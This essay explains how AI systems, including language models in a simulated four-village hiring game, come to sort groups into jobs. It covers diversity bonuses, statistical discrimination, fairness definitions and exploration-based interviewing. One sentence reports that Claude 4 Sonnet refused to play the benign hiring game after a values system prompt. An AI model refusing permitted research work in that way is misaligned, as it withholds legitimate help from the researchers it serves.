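# Rewarding diversity in AI allocation decisions when group differences may be real

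## When an AI allocates jobs and groups may differ

Allocation means repeatedly choosing which person gets which job, school place or other opportunity. Employers, universities and governments can now hand part of this work to AI systems, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such a system can learn from its own earlier placements, so when people from one demographic group do well in a job, it becomes more likely to send others from that group to it. If the groups are in fact equally good at the job, the system segregates them because of chance differences in early results. If they really differ, a rule that makes the system spread jobs evenly will put some people in jobs where they are more likely to fail.

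In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that psychologists had devised for human players. The model plays a hiring consultant for a town of about 100,000 people, whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The town has twenty kinds of job, including doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Vacancies come up one at a time, and one applicant from each village applies. The consultant knows nothing about the applicants except their village. It picks one and learns at once whether that person was a good fit. It fills forty vacancies this way and earns a point for every good hire. If the first doctor is a Tufa and does well, should the consultant hire another Tufa for the next medical job or try a Weki?

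### How sorting starts

Exploitation means choosing whatever looks best on the evidence so far, while exploration means choosing an option to learn about it. The consultant has to trade one off against the other because it sees outcomes only for the people it hires. If it hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds, it doesn't learn how the other three applicants would have done.

Suppose every villager would succeed at every job nine times in ten. A consultant that repeats whatever worked will probably succeed with its first two Tufa doctors, and its points give it no incentive to try another group. After ten medical vacancies, it may have hired ten Tufas and seen nine succeed. That is decent evidence that Tufas make good doctors, which is true, but not that they make better doctors than Wekis, because the consultant has never hired a Weki doctor.

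If the same thing happens with lawyers and janitors, but with a different village each time, the town ends up with stratification, which means that different groups are sorted into different kinds of job. Wu and colleagues put the twenty jobs into four classes and measured this sorting with a stratification index (SI). The index is based on the entropy of each group's hires, a standard measure of how widely something is spread. Hires spread evenly over the four classes have an entropy of 2 bits, and hires that all fall in one class have an entropy of 0. The index is 2 minus the average entropy across the groups, so it is 0 when every group is spread evenly over the four classes, 1 when each group is split evenly between two classes, and 2 when each group's hires all fall in one class.

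One remedy is a diversity bonus, an extra reward for choosing a group that the consultant has seldom chosen for that kind of job. In the experiment, it reduced stratification more reliably than the other remedies, but it lowered the success rate in a version of the game where each village really did have its own class of job.

### Judging people by a group average

In the 1970s, economists studied a closely related problem called statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by beliefs about the average of their group. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) traces the idea to two articles that people often cite together, although they explain inequality differently. Edmund Phelps (1972) assumed that groups already differ, for reasons he left unexplained, and that employers cannot see a worker's skill directly. Kenneth Arrow (1973)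 assumed that the groups start out identical and showed how employers' expectations could be self-fulfilling, since workers who expect little return from a skill have less reason to acquire it.

Phelps's employer combines two pieces of information, a test score and the average of the applicant's group:

estimated skill = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than test error. Suppose w is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and one from a group that averages 50. The employer gives the score a weight of 0.6 and the group average a weight of 0.4, and so estimates their skill at 66 and 62. The four-point gap comes entirely from the group averages. With a perfect test, w would be 1 and the group average would have no effect. The town's consultant has no test,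 so w is 0 and it estimates each applicant's skill from their village alone.

Arrow's version also shows that a group difference can be real now and still have started as nothing more than an expectation.

Statistical discrimination can rest on accurate or inaccurate beliefs, and it matters a good deal which kind a system holds. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought that employers' beliefs more or less had to be accurate in a competitive market. An employer who wrongly believed that white workers were more productive would overpay them and lose business to rivals who judged better, unless all current and potential employers made the same mistake. This argument doesn't apply to the consultant, because it has no rivals, and if it never hires a Weki doctor it never gets the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief. Economists were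 slow to take mistaken beliefs seriously. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the empirical literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered them.

### Equal rates and equal chances

Computer scientists approach the matter through yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question, here the share who would succeed in the job. Demographic parity requires that the employer select groups at equal rates:

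P(hired | group A) = P(hired | group B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a better standard, looks only at the people who would succeed:

P(hired | would succeed, group A) = P(hired | would succeed, group B)

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for 90 vacancies, and that a recruiter can somehow see exactly who would succeed.

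| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would succeed (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Hired, if the recruiter takes everyone who would succeed | 60 | 30 |
| Share of good applicants hired | 100% | 100% |
| Hired, if the recruiter takes equal numbers | 45 | 45 |
| Share of good applicants hired | 75% | 100% |

Hiring everyone who would succeed satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, and all 90 hires work out. Hiring equal numbers from each group satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, and only 75 hires work out, because fifteen people from group B who will not succeed are hired instead of fifteen from group A who would have. More generally, Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

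They also object that demographic parity does not guarantee fair treatment, since an employer could hire from both groups at the same rate but choose carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The chapter *Classification*, in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that the carelessly chosen hires then do worse, which gives their group a bad track record. This is a serious defect in a system that learns from track records, because the bad record influences its next decision.

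Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it depends on knowing who would succeed. In practice, the employer relies on recorded outcomes, which may contain label bias, a systematic error such as supervisors marking one group's good work as poor. The 30% base rate in the table would then partly reflect supervisors' errors.

Neither definition was designed for choosing among several kinds of job, and demographic parity can hold even when jobs are completely stratified. If each of the four villages fills all the jobs in one class and none in the others, each gets ten of the forty jobs. Overall hiring rates are then equal, but the stratification index is at its maximum. An auditor would have to compare rates within each class of job to detect the stratification.

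### Four meanings of a real association

All of this depends on the idea that groups may "really" differ, and people use that phrase to mean at least four different things. The loosest meaning concerns who holds the job today. Another concerns how often each group's members succeed when they do the job. Groups can easily differ in one of these ways but not the other.

In a hypothetical port with two groups, hill people and harbour people, nine in ten stonemasons are hill people because the masons' guild admitted nobody else for a century. Since the guild opened to both groups, 85% of apprentices from each have passed their trial pieces. Among the port's court interpreters, a town rule gives each group half the posts, but harbour people interpret successfully in 80% of hearings and hill people in 60%. A system that learned from staff lists would steer harbour people away from masonry without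 justification and fail to detect the difference in interpreting.

A third meaning is that a gap remains between individuals with the same education, experience and so on. Suppose that interpreters who are fluent in the sailors' language succeed in 90% of hearings and the rest in 50%, whichever group they belong to, and that three quarters of harbour people are fluent but only a quarter of hill people. These figures produce the 80% and 60% success rates above. The difference is real, but it disappears among equally fluent interpreters, so a court that can test fluency has no use for the group label.

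*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known case with a similar pattern, though it concerns admission rather than success. In graduate admissions data from the 1970s, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the departments that were harder to get into.

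A gap that disappears in this way may still reflect discrimination, depending on what the comparison holds fixed. *Classification* gives the example of an employer who demands more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. Comparing people with equal education would hide this discrimination completely. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) notes that biased policing gives equally qualified applicants unequal criminal records, so a race-neutral hiring rule still treats them unequally. The 2025 version of the paper reports a field experiment in which racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. A person's work experience can therefore reflect earlier employers' decisions as well as ability.

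The strongest claim is that group membership itself causes the gap. To test this, researchers draw a diagram with arrows, for instance from sex to choice of department and from both to admission, and ask what would happen if they changed sex and held the department fixed. This works only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this is true of sex or race. The diagram treats sex as a trait separate from its effects, but they argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. In the port, growing up on the quay among foreign sailors may be part of what it means to be harbour people. If so, asking what membership does apart from that upbringing would mean asking about a different group.

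If they are right, the causal question may often have no clear answer. The consultant can predict who will succeed without one. The second meaning is enough for that, and the best term for it is group-job association, a difference between groups in how likely their members are to succeed at a given kind of job. Education and causes matter again in deciding whether anyone should act on the difference or try to remove it.

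### Two cases and four positions

The consultant may face either of two cases. In the no-difference case, all groups succeed equally often at every job. At a success rate of 90%, forty hires bring 36 successes on average however the consultant distributes them, so spreading the jobs does not reduce the expected number of successes. In the real-difference case, some groups succeed more often at some jobs. In one variant by Wu and colleagues, each village succeeds 90% of the time in its best class of job, 85% and 80% in the next two, and 75% in its worst, and no two villages share a best class or a worst class. Perfect matching still brings 36 successes on average, while an even spread brings 33 and locking every village into its worst class brings 30. Even where differences are real, then, sorting people is better than mixing them only if the sorting is roughly right. The consultant does not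 know which case it is in, and forty noisy outcomes may not be enough to find out.

There are four positions on how an AI should allocate jobs when groups may differ. The first is to reward exploration, because a system without that reward will treat early luck as a difference between groups. The second is to put accuracy first and place people where the evidence suggests they will succeed. On this view, when base rates differ, placing groups at equal rates leads to more failed placements. The third holds that biased data creates much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment, since the records that suggest it are partly a product of unequal treatment. The fourth is to decide by context, which requires difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently where the facts or stated values call for it and alike where they do not.

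## A simulated hiring game: what the diversity bonus gained and lost

The hiring game began as an experiment on people. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) tested whether stereotypes could form when the groups did not differ and nobody had a motive to favour any of them. They invented the town and its four villages so that no player would belong to a village or have heard anything about it. Every village had the same number of available workers, and every worker had a 90% chance of success in every job.

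To choose jobs for the game, the researchers had a hundred people rate 24 real occupations for competence, warmth and related qualities, then kept the 20 that fell clearly into one of four classes. The raters saw doctors and teachers as warm and competent, lawyers and bankers as competent but cold, childcare aides and waiters as warm but less competent, and janitors and cashiers as neither warm nor competent. A village that ends up in the janitors' class therefore also gets that class's reputation.

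The main experiment had 403 players, who earned $3 plus a cent for every good hire. About half hired as they liked, while the others watched the mayor hire at random. Players who made their own choices spread the villages less evenly over the jobs, scoring 2.17 on a measure of variety, compared with 2.65 for the mayor. When Bai and colleagues then asked players to fill future jobs from a hundred new applicants per village, those who had made their own choices again chose less variety than those who had watched the mayor. The players who had chosen for themselves also rated the villages as further apart in warmth and competence, although every village had performed equally well.

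### What the models did

Wu and colleagues gave language models nearly the same instructions. Earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, so the model learned from them without being retrained between hires. In some runs it had to answer immediately, and in others it had to write out its reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Each model played thirty games of forty hires. Wu and colleagues released the paper in November 2025, revised it in July 2026 and presented it that month at ICML, a leading conference on machine learning.

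The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the villages' hires. If p is the share of a village's hires in a given class, then

entropy of a village = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum Σ runs over the four classes. Take a village with 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in another, 10% in a third and none in the fourth. Its entropy is 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33, or about 1.16 bits. If all four villages looked like that, each with its own favourite class, the index would be 0.84, which happens to be the average for human players. The patterns in the right-hand column of this table are illustrations of the same kind, chosen to match each score.

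| Who made the hires | Stratification index | A split of each village's hires that gives this score |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| Human players | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

Random assignment scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because the games are short. Each village gets about ten jobs, and ten random draws rarely fall evenly over four classes. It therefore makes sense to measure the other scores from 0.25. By that measure, frontier models (the most capable in the test) sorted people on average about twice as much as the human players did.

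When the four job classes come up equally often and each village is weighted by its number of hires, the index also equals the mutual information between village and job class, which is the number of bits someone learns about a worker's job class from knowing the worker's village. At 2 bits, knowing the village is enough to identify the class. But with this weighting, a consultant that gave all forty jobs to Tufas would score 0, because Tufas would be spread evenly over the classes and nobody else would have a job. To catch that, an auditor would also need to compare overall hiring rates.

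### Where the sorting came from

To test whether the models had preferences about Tufas and Wekis before play, Wu and colleagues had five of them fill single vacancies with no hiring history, 400 for each model and prompt style. The scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234. All were below the random baseline, but that baseline was for forty hires. Chance raises the index much less over 400 hires, where random choice would score only about 0.02. The higher scores, such as 0.234 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.190 for Qwen 2.5 72B when they answered without reasoning, may therefore reflect a mild initial preference. They are still far below 1.39, so most of the sorting must have developed during play.

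The researchers also measured how much each village's mix of jobs changed from one game to the next. It changed more with invented villages than when they substituted real ethnic labels, as one would expect if early luck decides who becomes a doctor. The doctors might be Aimas in one game and Rekus in another.

Models sorted people to a similar degree as in the hiring game when they had to settle refugees in Canadian cities or assign conscripts to branches of an army. Having the model work as an agent, alternating between written reasoning and actions through a software tool, did not help either. In that version GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42.

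The choice of model did make a difference. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports results for models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The model that sorted people the most was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Within families of models, newer and larger versions tended to sort more than older and smaller ones. Standard bias tests, which ask a model one question at a time, show the opposite trend, so a developer who relied on them would think the problem was shrinking.

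Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes and so favour a village that has done well in similar jobs. That seems right but incomplete, because the scoring of the game matters at least as much. A model loses no points by sorting when every village succeeds equally often, so greater skill at earning points does not prevent sorting.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The trend within families is some reason to expect later models to sort people even more, but not a strong one, because a model that plans further ahead might try all four villages before settling on one. Rerunning the game with current models would show whether they sort people more.

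### Reasoning, randomness and appeals to fairness

Chain-of-thought prompts, which make the model reason before it hires, helped in some conditions, particularly when successes were rare, but they didn't solve the problem. Reasoning about the record doesn't help much if the record contains nothing about Weki doctors. o3, a model built to reason at length, had the worst score of all.

Another option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Most of the remedies had limited effect, and temperature is a weak one because it adds the most randomness when the model is undecided, whereas the problem here is that the model develops a strong preference too soon. Suppose a model picks a Tufa with a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest among the other three villages. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the figure for Tufas only to about 98.6%. Over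 ten vacancies, the model would most likely still hire only Tufas.

Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% had a larger effect. Most models then sorted people less, though Wu and colleagues left out the reasoning models to save money. Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o answering directly and Claude 4 Sonnet with chain-of-thought both scored below the random baseline.

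There are two reasons to expect this. First, at a 90% success rate, another village could be at most ten percentage points better, so a consultant has little to gain by looking, whereas at 10% another village could in principle be far better. Second, a consultant that switches villages after each failed hire has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) at the lower rate of trying all four villages in a class without a single success, so it is unlikely to become attached to Tufas.

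Employers can't use this as a remedy, though, because it would mean making everyone worse at their jobs. The researchers therefore tried more realistic success rates. They asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each of the twenty jobs and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%, as the true rates. GPT-4o had done best of all the models at 10%, but with the new rates it scored 0.82 when answering directly and 0.60 with reasoning. Both scores were better than its results at 90% and well above random.

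Then there is simply asking. Wu and colleagues wrote three appeals:

- a request in the instructions to "try to be fair in your decisions";
- a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the task, describing it as an assistant that values equality, fairness and honesty, among other things;
- a description of the town as one that shares a norm of valuing diversity.

These sometimes reduced sorting, though by much less than the bonus did. Claude 4 Sonnet refused to play after the system prompt about values.

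It isn't surprising that the appeals had little effect. A consultant told to be fair may already count its approach as fair, because it considers all four applicants each time and hires from the village with the best record in that kind of job. The request leaves out the fact that the other villages have no record, and it doesn't change what earns points.

### Paying for variety

The diversity bonus changes what earns points. In this version the mayor announces that he will pay extra for variety, and that the extra payment falls each time the consultant hires from a group it has hired for that job before. The formula is

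diversity bonus = 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same village whom the consultant has already hired in that class of job. A first Weki in the doctors' class earns a bonus of 1, a second earns 1/2, a third 1/3 and a tenth 1/10. The bonus comes on top of the usual point for a good hire. A first hire who succeeds is therefore worth 2 points, and a first hire who fails is worth 1, nearly as much as the 1.1 points for a tenth hire who succeeds.

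Over a whole game, the bonus creates a strong incentive to mix villages. Suppose there are ten vacancies in each of the four classes. A consultant that fills each class from a single village earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 = 2.93 points per class, or 11.7 over four classes. A consultant that divides each class as evenly as possible, with three hires from each of two villages and two from each of the others, earns 6.67 points per class, or 26.7 over four classes. In the no-difference case, both can expect the same number of good hires, so the consultant that mixes villages finishes 15 points ahead.

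The bonus had a large effect on the models. Gemini kept sorting people, but almost every other model and prompt style scored below both random assignment and the people who played with the same bonus. Scoring below random means the models were actively balancing the villages, because chance would have produced less even results.

People respond to the bonus too. Bai and colleagues tested it in a second experiment with 807 players, about 200 of whom had the bonus. The bonus raised the variety of their hires from 2.13 to 2.53 on the same measure as before, most of the way to the 2.65 the random mayor scored in the first experiment.

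Wu and colleagues conclude that models act on values far better when the incentive is concrete and measurable. Their results fit that conclusion but do not quite establish it, because the announcement also works as an instruction. "Try to be fair" leaves the model to decide what fairness requires, whereas the mayor's announcement describes a particular behaviour, hiring from groups not yet hired for this job. A model could follow that as a rule without weighing any points, and the announcement doesn't even contain the formula. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the models the same rule with no bonus attached, or by varying the size of the bonus to see whether the models' hiring changed with it.

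The difference matters once variety means losing points elsewhere. A model that weighs points will give up some variety when the loss is large, but one that follows a rule will keep rotating the villages however many points it loses.

### When each village has its own kind of job

So far the villages have been identical, and the bonus has not reduced the number of good hires. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues instead secretly matched each village with one class of job, so the right policy was to find the matches and stick to them. Here the bonus lowered the success rate. Once the consultant has found the right village for a class, each further hire from that village earns a smaller bonus, while a hire from a wrong village may still earn the full one.

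This is a severe test, because real groups seldom differ so sharply in the jobs they suit, and mixing them loses fewer successful hires when the differences are smaller. But it shows that the stratification index can't measure fairness on its own. A consultant that placed everyone perfectly in the hidden-match version would score 2, which in the original game would mean that it had segregated a town for no reason. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often people from each village would have succeeded in the jobs they didn't get.

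The researchers say the bonus is limited as a general-purpose remedy, and they see the central problem as knowing when to apply it.

### A worked example

The following example applies the actual formula to invented numbers to estimate the loss from the bonus in the hidden-match version. Each class has ten openings. Hires from the class's matched village succeed with a probability of 0.9, and hires from the other three villages succeed with a probability of 0.1. The consultant knows all this and wants to maximise its expected points from good hires and bonuses combined.

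Because the bonus counts hires separately in each class, it is enough to work out one class and multiply by four. The value of a hire is its chance of success plus its bonus:

- The matched village's first hire is worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Its next hires are worth 1.4, 1.23, 1.15, 1.10, 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03, and the value keeps falling slowly towards 0.9.
- Any other village's first hire is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and its second is worth 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

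The consultant fills ten openings with the ten most valuable hires, seven from the matched village and one from each of the others. An eighth hire from the matched village would be worth 1.03, less than a first hire from an unmatched village. A second hire from an unmatched village is never worth making because its value, 0.6, is below that of any hire from the matched village.

The expected number of good hires per class is 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.6, or 26.4 over the whole game. Filling every job from the matched village would give 36 good hires. An even spread puts ten people in their matched class and thirty elsewhere, which gives 10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 12. The next table compares these three policies with the original game, where everyone succeeds with probability 0.9.

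| Hires in each class | Bonus points | Good hires, everyone at 0.9 | Total points | Good hires, hidden match | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one village (the matched one, if there is a match) | 11.7 | 36 | 47.7 | 36 | 47.7 |
| Seven from that village, one from each of the others | 22.4 | 36 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 48.8 |
| Two or three from each village | 26.7 | 36 | 62.7 | 12 | 38.7 |

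When the villages are identical, the even spread easily scores highest and makes no placement worse. With hidden matches, the best policy makes 9.6 fewer good hires than perfect matching and scores about one point higher. It also reduces the stratification index from 2 to 0.64, but nearly ten people fail in jobs that others would have done well. For the town, this looks like a bad trade unless the mixing is worth a good deal in itself.

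The even spread is worse on both counts. It brings 12 good hires and scores ten points less than the best policy, so a consultant that rotated the villages here would fail even by the mayor's own scheme. This is one reason it matters whether models weigh the bonus or just follow the announcement. Most of them spread their hires very evenly across the villages when the villages were identical, and if they did the same in this example, they would lose two thirds of the good hires.

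### The size of the bonus

The result also depends on how large the bonus is compared with the gap in success rates. Let the bonus be b / (1 + n), so that b is 1 in the actual experiment. Replacing the matched village's kth hire with another village's jth hire pays off when

b × (1/j − 1/k) > gap

In the example, the gap is 0.8. The first change to consider is replacing the matched village's tenth hire with a first hire from another village. This is worthwhile if b × (1 − 1/10) is more than 0.8, which means b must be above about 0.89. Below that, a fully informed consultant ignores the bonus and fills every opening from the matched village. Just above it, the consultant starts giving openings to other villages, and by 0.92 it gives them three in each class. Nothing more changes until b passes 2.24, when second hires from the unmatched villages become worthwhile.

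| Success rate of unmatched villages | Size of bonus (b) | Matched hires per ten openings | Good hires out of forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 26.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 31.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 31.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 36 |

A bonus of half the size would have done no damage in the example. It would also have worked in the original game, which has no gap, so any positive bonus makes an even spread the best policy. But a small bonus is enough only for a consultant that can calculate like this one. If a model already wrongly estimates that Tufas make much better doctors, that error has the same effect as a real gap, and a small bonus will not outweigh it. The designer has to choose b without knowing whether the gap in the model's estimates is real.

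The proportion of good hires lost to the bonus also depends on the length of the game. With a hundred openings in each class instead of ten, the informed consultant would still hire only one person from each unmatched village per class. It would again lose 9.6 good hires, but that would be less than 3% of 360. The proportion is larger in a game of forty hires partly because the first few hires make up so much of the game.

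A consultant that started without knowing which village was right for each class would have to make some of these hires anyway, since it could only find out by trying villages that might be wrong. It would learn quickly, because the success rates are as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. If the first Weki doctor fails, the chance that Wekis are the match for that class drops from 25% to under 4%. But the bonus for hiring a second Weki doctor is half a point whether the first one succeeded or failed.

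## The case for rewarding exploration

An employer who overrates a group usually discovers the mistake by seeing how its hires from that group perform, but one who underrates a group stops hiring from it and so never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. This asymmetry is the main reason to reward a decision-maker for trying groups it knows little about, even if nobody values diversity for its own sake.

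### How a false belief survives

Take two of the town's villages, the Tufas and the Wekis, and suppose that 90% of each would succeed as doctors. A consultant with no bonus tries two doctors from each village and then always hires from the village with the better record. There is a 31% chance that one village starts with two successes and the other with one or none.

Say the Tufas have two successes out of two and the Wekis one out of two, so the consultant estimates that Tufas succeed 100% of the time and Wekis 50%. Both estimates are wrong, but the consultant now keeps picking Tufas, so only the Tufa estimate gets corrected. It gradually falls to about 90% as more results come in, while the Weki estimate stays at 50%. The consultant would go back to the Wekis only if the Tufa record also fell to 50%, and the chance of that ever happening is 1 in 81.

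Here the procedure harms the Wekis without harming the town's patients. But the consultant would follow the same procedure if the Wekis were better. If 90% of Wekis and 80% of Tufas would succeed, it has at least an 11% chance of settling on the Tufas, which would mean about 100 more failed placements over 1,000 vacancies. Trying ten more people from each village before deciding would add about one failed placement and might prevent that mistake, though the extra trials might not reveal which village is better.

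Language models have trouble finding real differences too. Wu and colleagues tested two models on a variant of the hiring game where each village has its own best class of job. After forty hires, they asked the models which village was best for a job in each class. The models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the game to eighty hires didn't help. The differences were small, so even a model that explored carefully might have struggled, but a model that keeps hiring from its early favourites learns little from extra rounds.

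The people harmed by exploration may not be the ones who benefit from it. Someone hired partly as an experiment may fail in the job, while the knowledge gained helps later applicants. Exploration also takes time to produce benefits, so an employer with thousands of posts to fill has more to gain from it than one with forty. Exploring through interviews does less harm than exploring through hiring, because a wrong choice wastes some staff time but nobody has to fail at work.

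### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the idea on decisions about whom to interview. They used 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company from 2016 to early 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, yet nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires.

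The researchers built two algorithms from the interviews of 2016 and 2017 and had them choose among the 39,947 people who applied later. The first used supervised learning, the standard method, in which a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome. Here the outcome was whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer after an interview. This algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The second made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

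score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

This upper-confidence-bound rule ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly be. The multiplier 1.96 puts the score at the top of a 95% confidence range. Both algorithms updated their predictions after every hundred applicants.

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the data. For a single rare trait, such as a theatre degree, it is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data with that trait. Suppose the data contain 1,000 economists and 100 theatre graduates, and the predicted chance of a hire is 30% for an economist and 20% for a theatre graduate. With a bonus of twice the uncertainty term, the economist scores 0.36 and the theatre graduate scores 0.40 and gets the interview. If the firm later has records of 1,000 theatre graduates and the prediction is still 20%, the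 theatre graduate's score falls to 0.26 and the economist gets the interview.

The next table gives the results, including two variants that Li and colleagues tried. The yield is the estimated share of interviewees whom the firm would hire.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Learning with an uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
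| The same, without seeing race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | slightly below 27% |
| Standard learning with group quotas | 19% | about 10% |

Compared with the recruiters, exploration more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees and nearly tripled the yield. Both algorithms also picked more women than the recruiters did.

But the recruiters were easy to beat. Among the people they interviewed, how strongly recruiters tended to favour an applicant was almost unrelated to whether the firm hired that person. The standard learning algorithm is a better benchmark for judging the effect of exploration. Compared with it, the exploring algorithm produced five fewer hires per hundred interviews, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees was 20 percentage points higher. Li and colleagues suggest that exploration led the algorithm to pick some weaker applicants, particularly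 early on. By the end of the period the two algorithms had almost the same yield, although the estimates are too noisy to be sure that the gap closed.

### Estimating hires that never happened

These yields are estimates because nobody knows how applicants who were never interviewed would have done. The researchers dealt with this in three ways.

The researchers began with the people whom the firm had interviewed. They trained a model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then compared the top quarter of interviewees as ranked by this model and by the exploring algorithm. The firm hired 20% of the people whom only the exploring algorithm put in its top quarter, and 6% of those whom only the imitation model put there. This comparison might still be unfair to the recruiters, whose main contribution could have been to weed out hopeless applicants before the interviews.

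The second approach covers everyone the algorithms would have picked, using interviewed applicants to represent similar people who had no interview. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a certain type, each of those interviewees counts twenty times. The yields in the table come from this method. It works only if recruiters did not choose interviewees using relevant information that is missing from the data. That is plausible here, since recruiters never met the applicants and mostly saw the same standardised information as the researchers.

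For the third, Li and colleagues relied on the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Strict recruiters did not choose better interviewees than lenient ones, which suggests that they weren't spotting hidden quality and supports the second approach. They also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. That difference favors the algorithm, but it is well within the margin of error.

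The evidence that both algorithms chose better than the recruiters is therefore fairly strong. However, all three approaches define a good applicant as one the firm would hire. If the firm's interviewers undervalue some group, the yields will reflect that.

There is less evidence that the algorithm learned by exploring. Li and colleagues saw no sign of learning by either algorithm in the real data, and the share of Black and Hispanic people whom the exploring algorithm chose did not fall over time. They infer that these applicants did well enough to keep their share from falling. Another possible explanation is that the bonus had little chance to shrink. The algorithm could learn only about people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so if it picked fifty theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn only from those five.

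To observe how the algorithms learn, the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the firm would have hired every one of them. The exploring algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the standard one, which rarely chose Black applicants and so collected little evidence of it.

### Why the quota did so badly

The quota required the standard algorithm to select applicants from each group roughly in proportion to the group's share of the pool. Under the quota, it selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than exploration did, yet its yield was only about 10%.

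Having to interview weak minority applicants can't account for the drop in the firm's yield from 32% to 10%. Compared with unrestricted standard learning, the quota moved only about 17 of every 100 interviews from one group to another. Even if the firm would have hired all 17 people who lost their interviews and none of their replacements, the yield would still have been about 15%.

Li and colleagues attribute the quota's poor performance to its timing. They applied it to each batch of a hundred applicants, which meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic person per batch no matter how many excellent candidates it contained. The exploring algorithm could choose many from one batch and few from the next. The result is a good argument against rigid quotas over small batches, but a quota over a whole year might do much better.

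The version that could not see race, ethnicity or gender still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, because the bonus rewards any unusual characteristic, including an uncommon education or work history.

### Why small groups get stuck

A large firm can use what it learns from exploring, but a small employer who hires once in ten years bears the risk of hiring an unfamiliar candidate while other employers benefit from the information. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, study a market made up entirely of such small employers. They model it as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

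Each firm hires one worker and wants the most skilled candidate. It can see how every earlier hire in the market turned out, along with each candidate's characteristics, such as exam results and reference letters. Firms don't know at first how these characteristics relate to skill, and they learn this separately for each group because the same letter may mean different things in different cultures. The groups are in fact identical, and no firm is prejudiced.

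If the first few minority workers happen to do badly, firms will underestimate the rest. Whether firms correct this mistake depends on how many candidates each group has. With one candidate from each group per vacancy, the majority candidate will sometimes be poor enough that a firm hires the minority candidate despite underestimating them. That hire gives firms more data, which improves their estimate.

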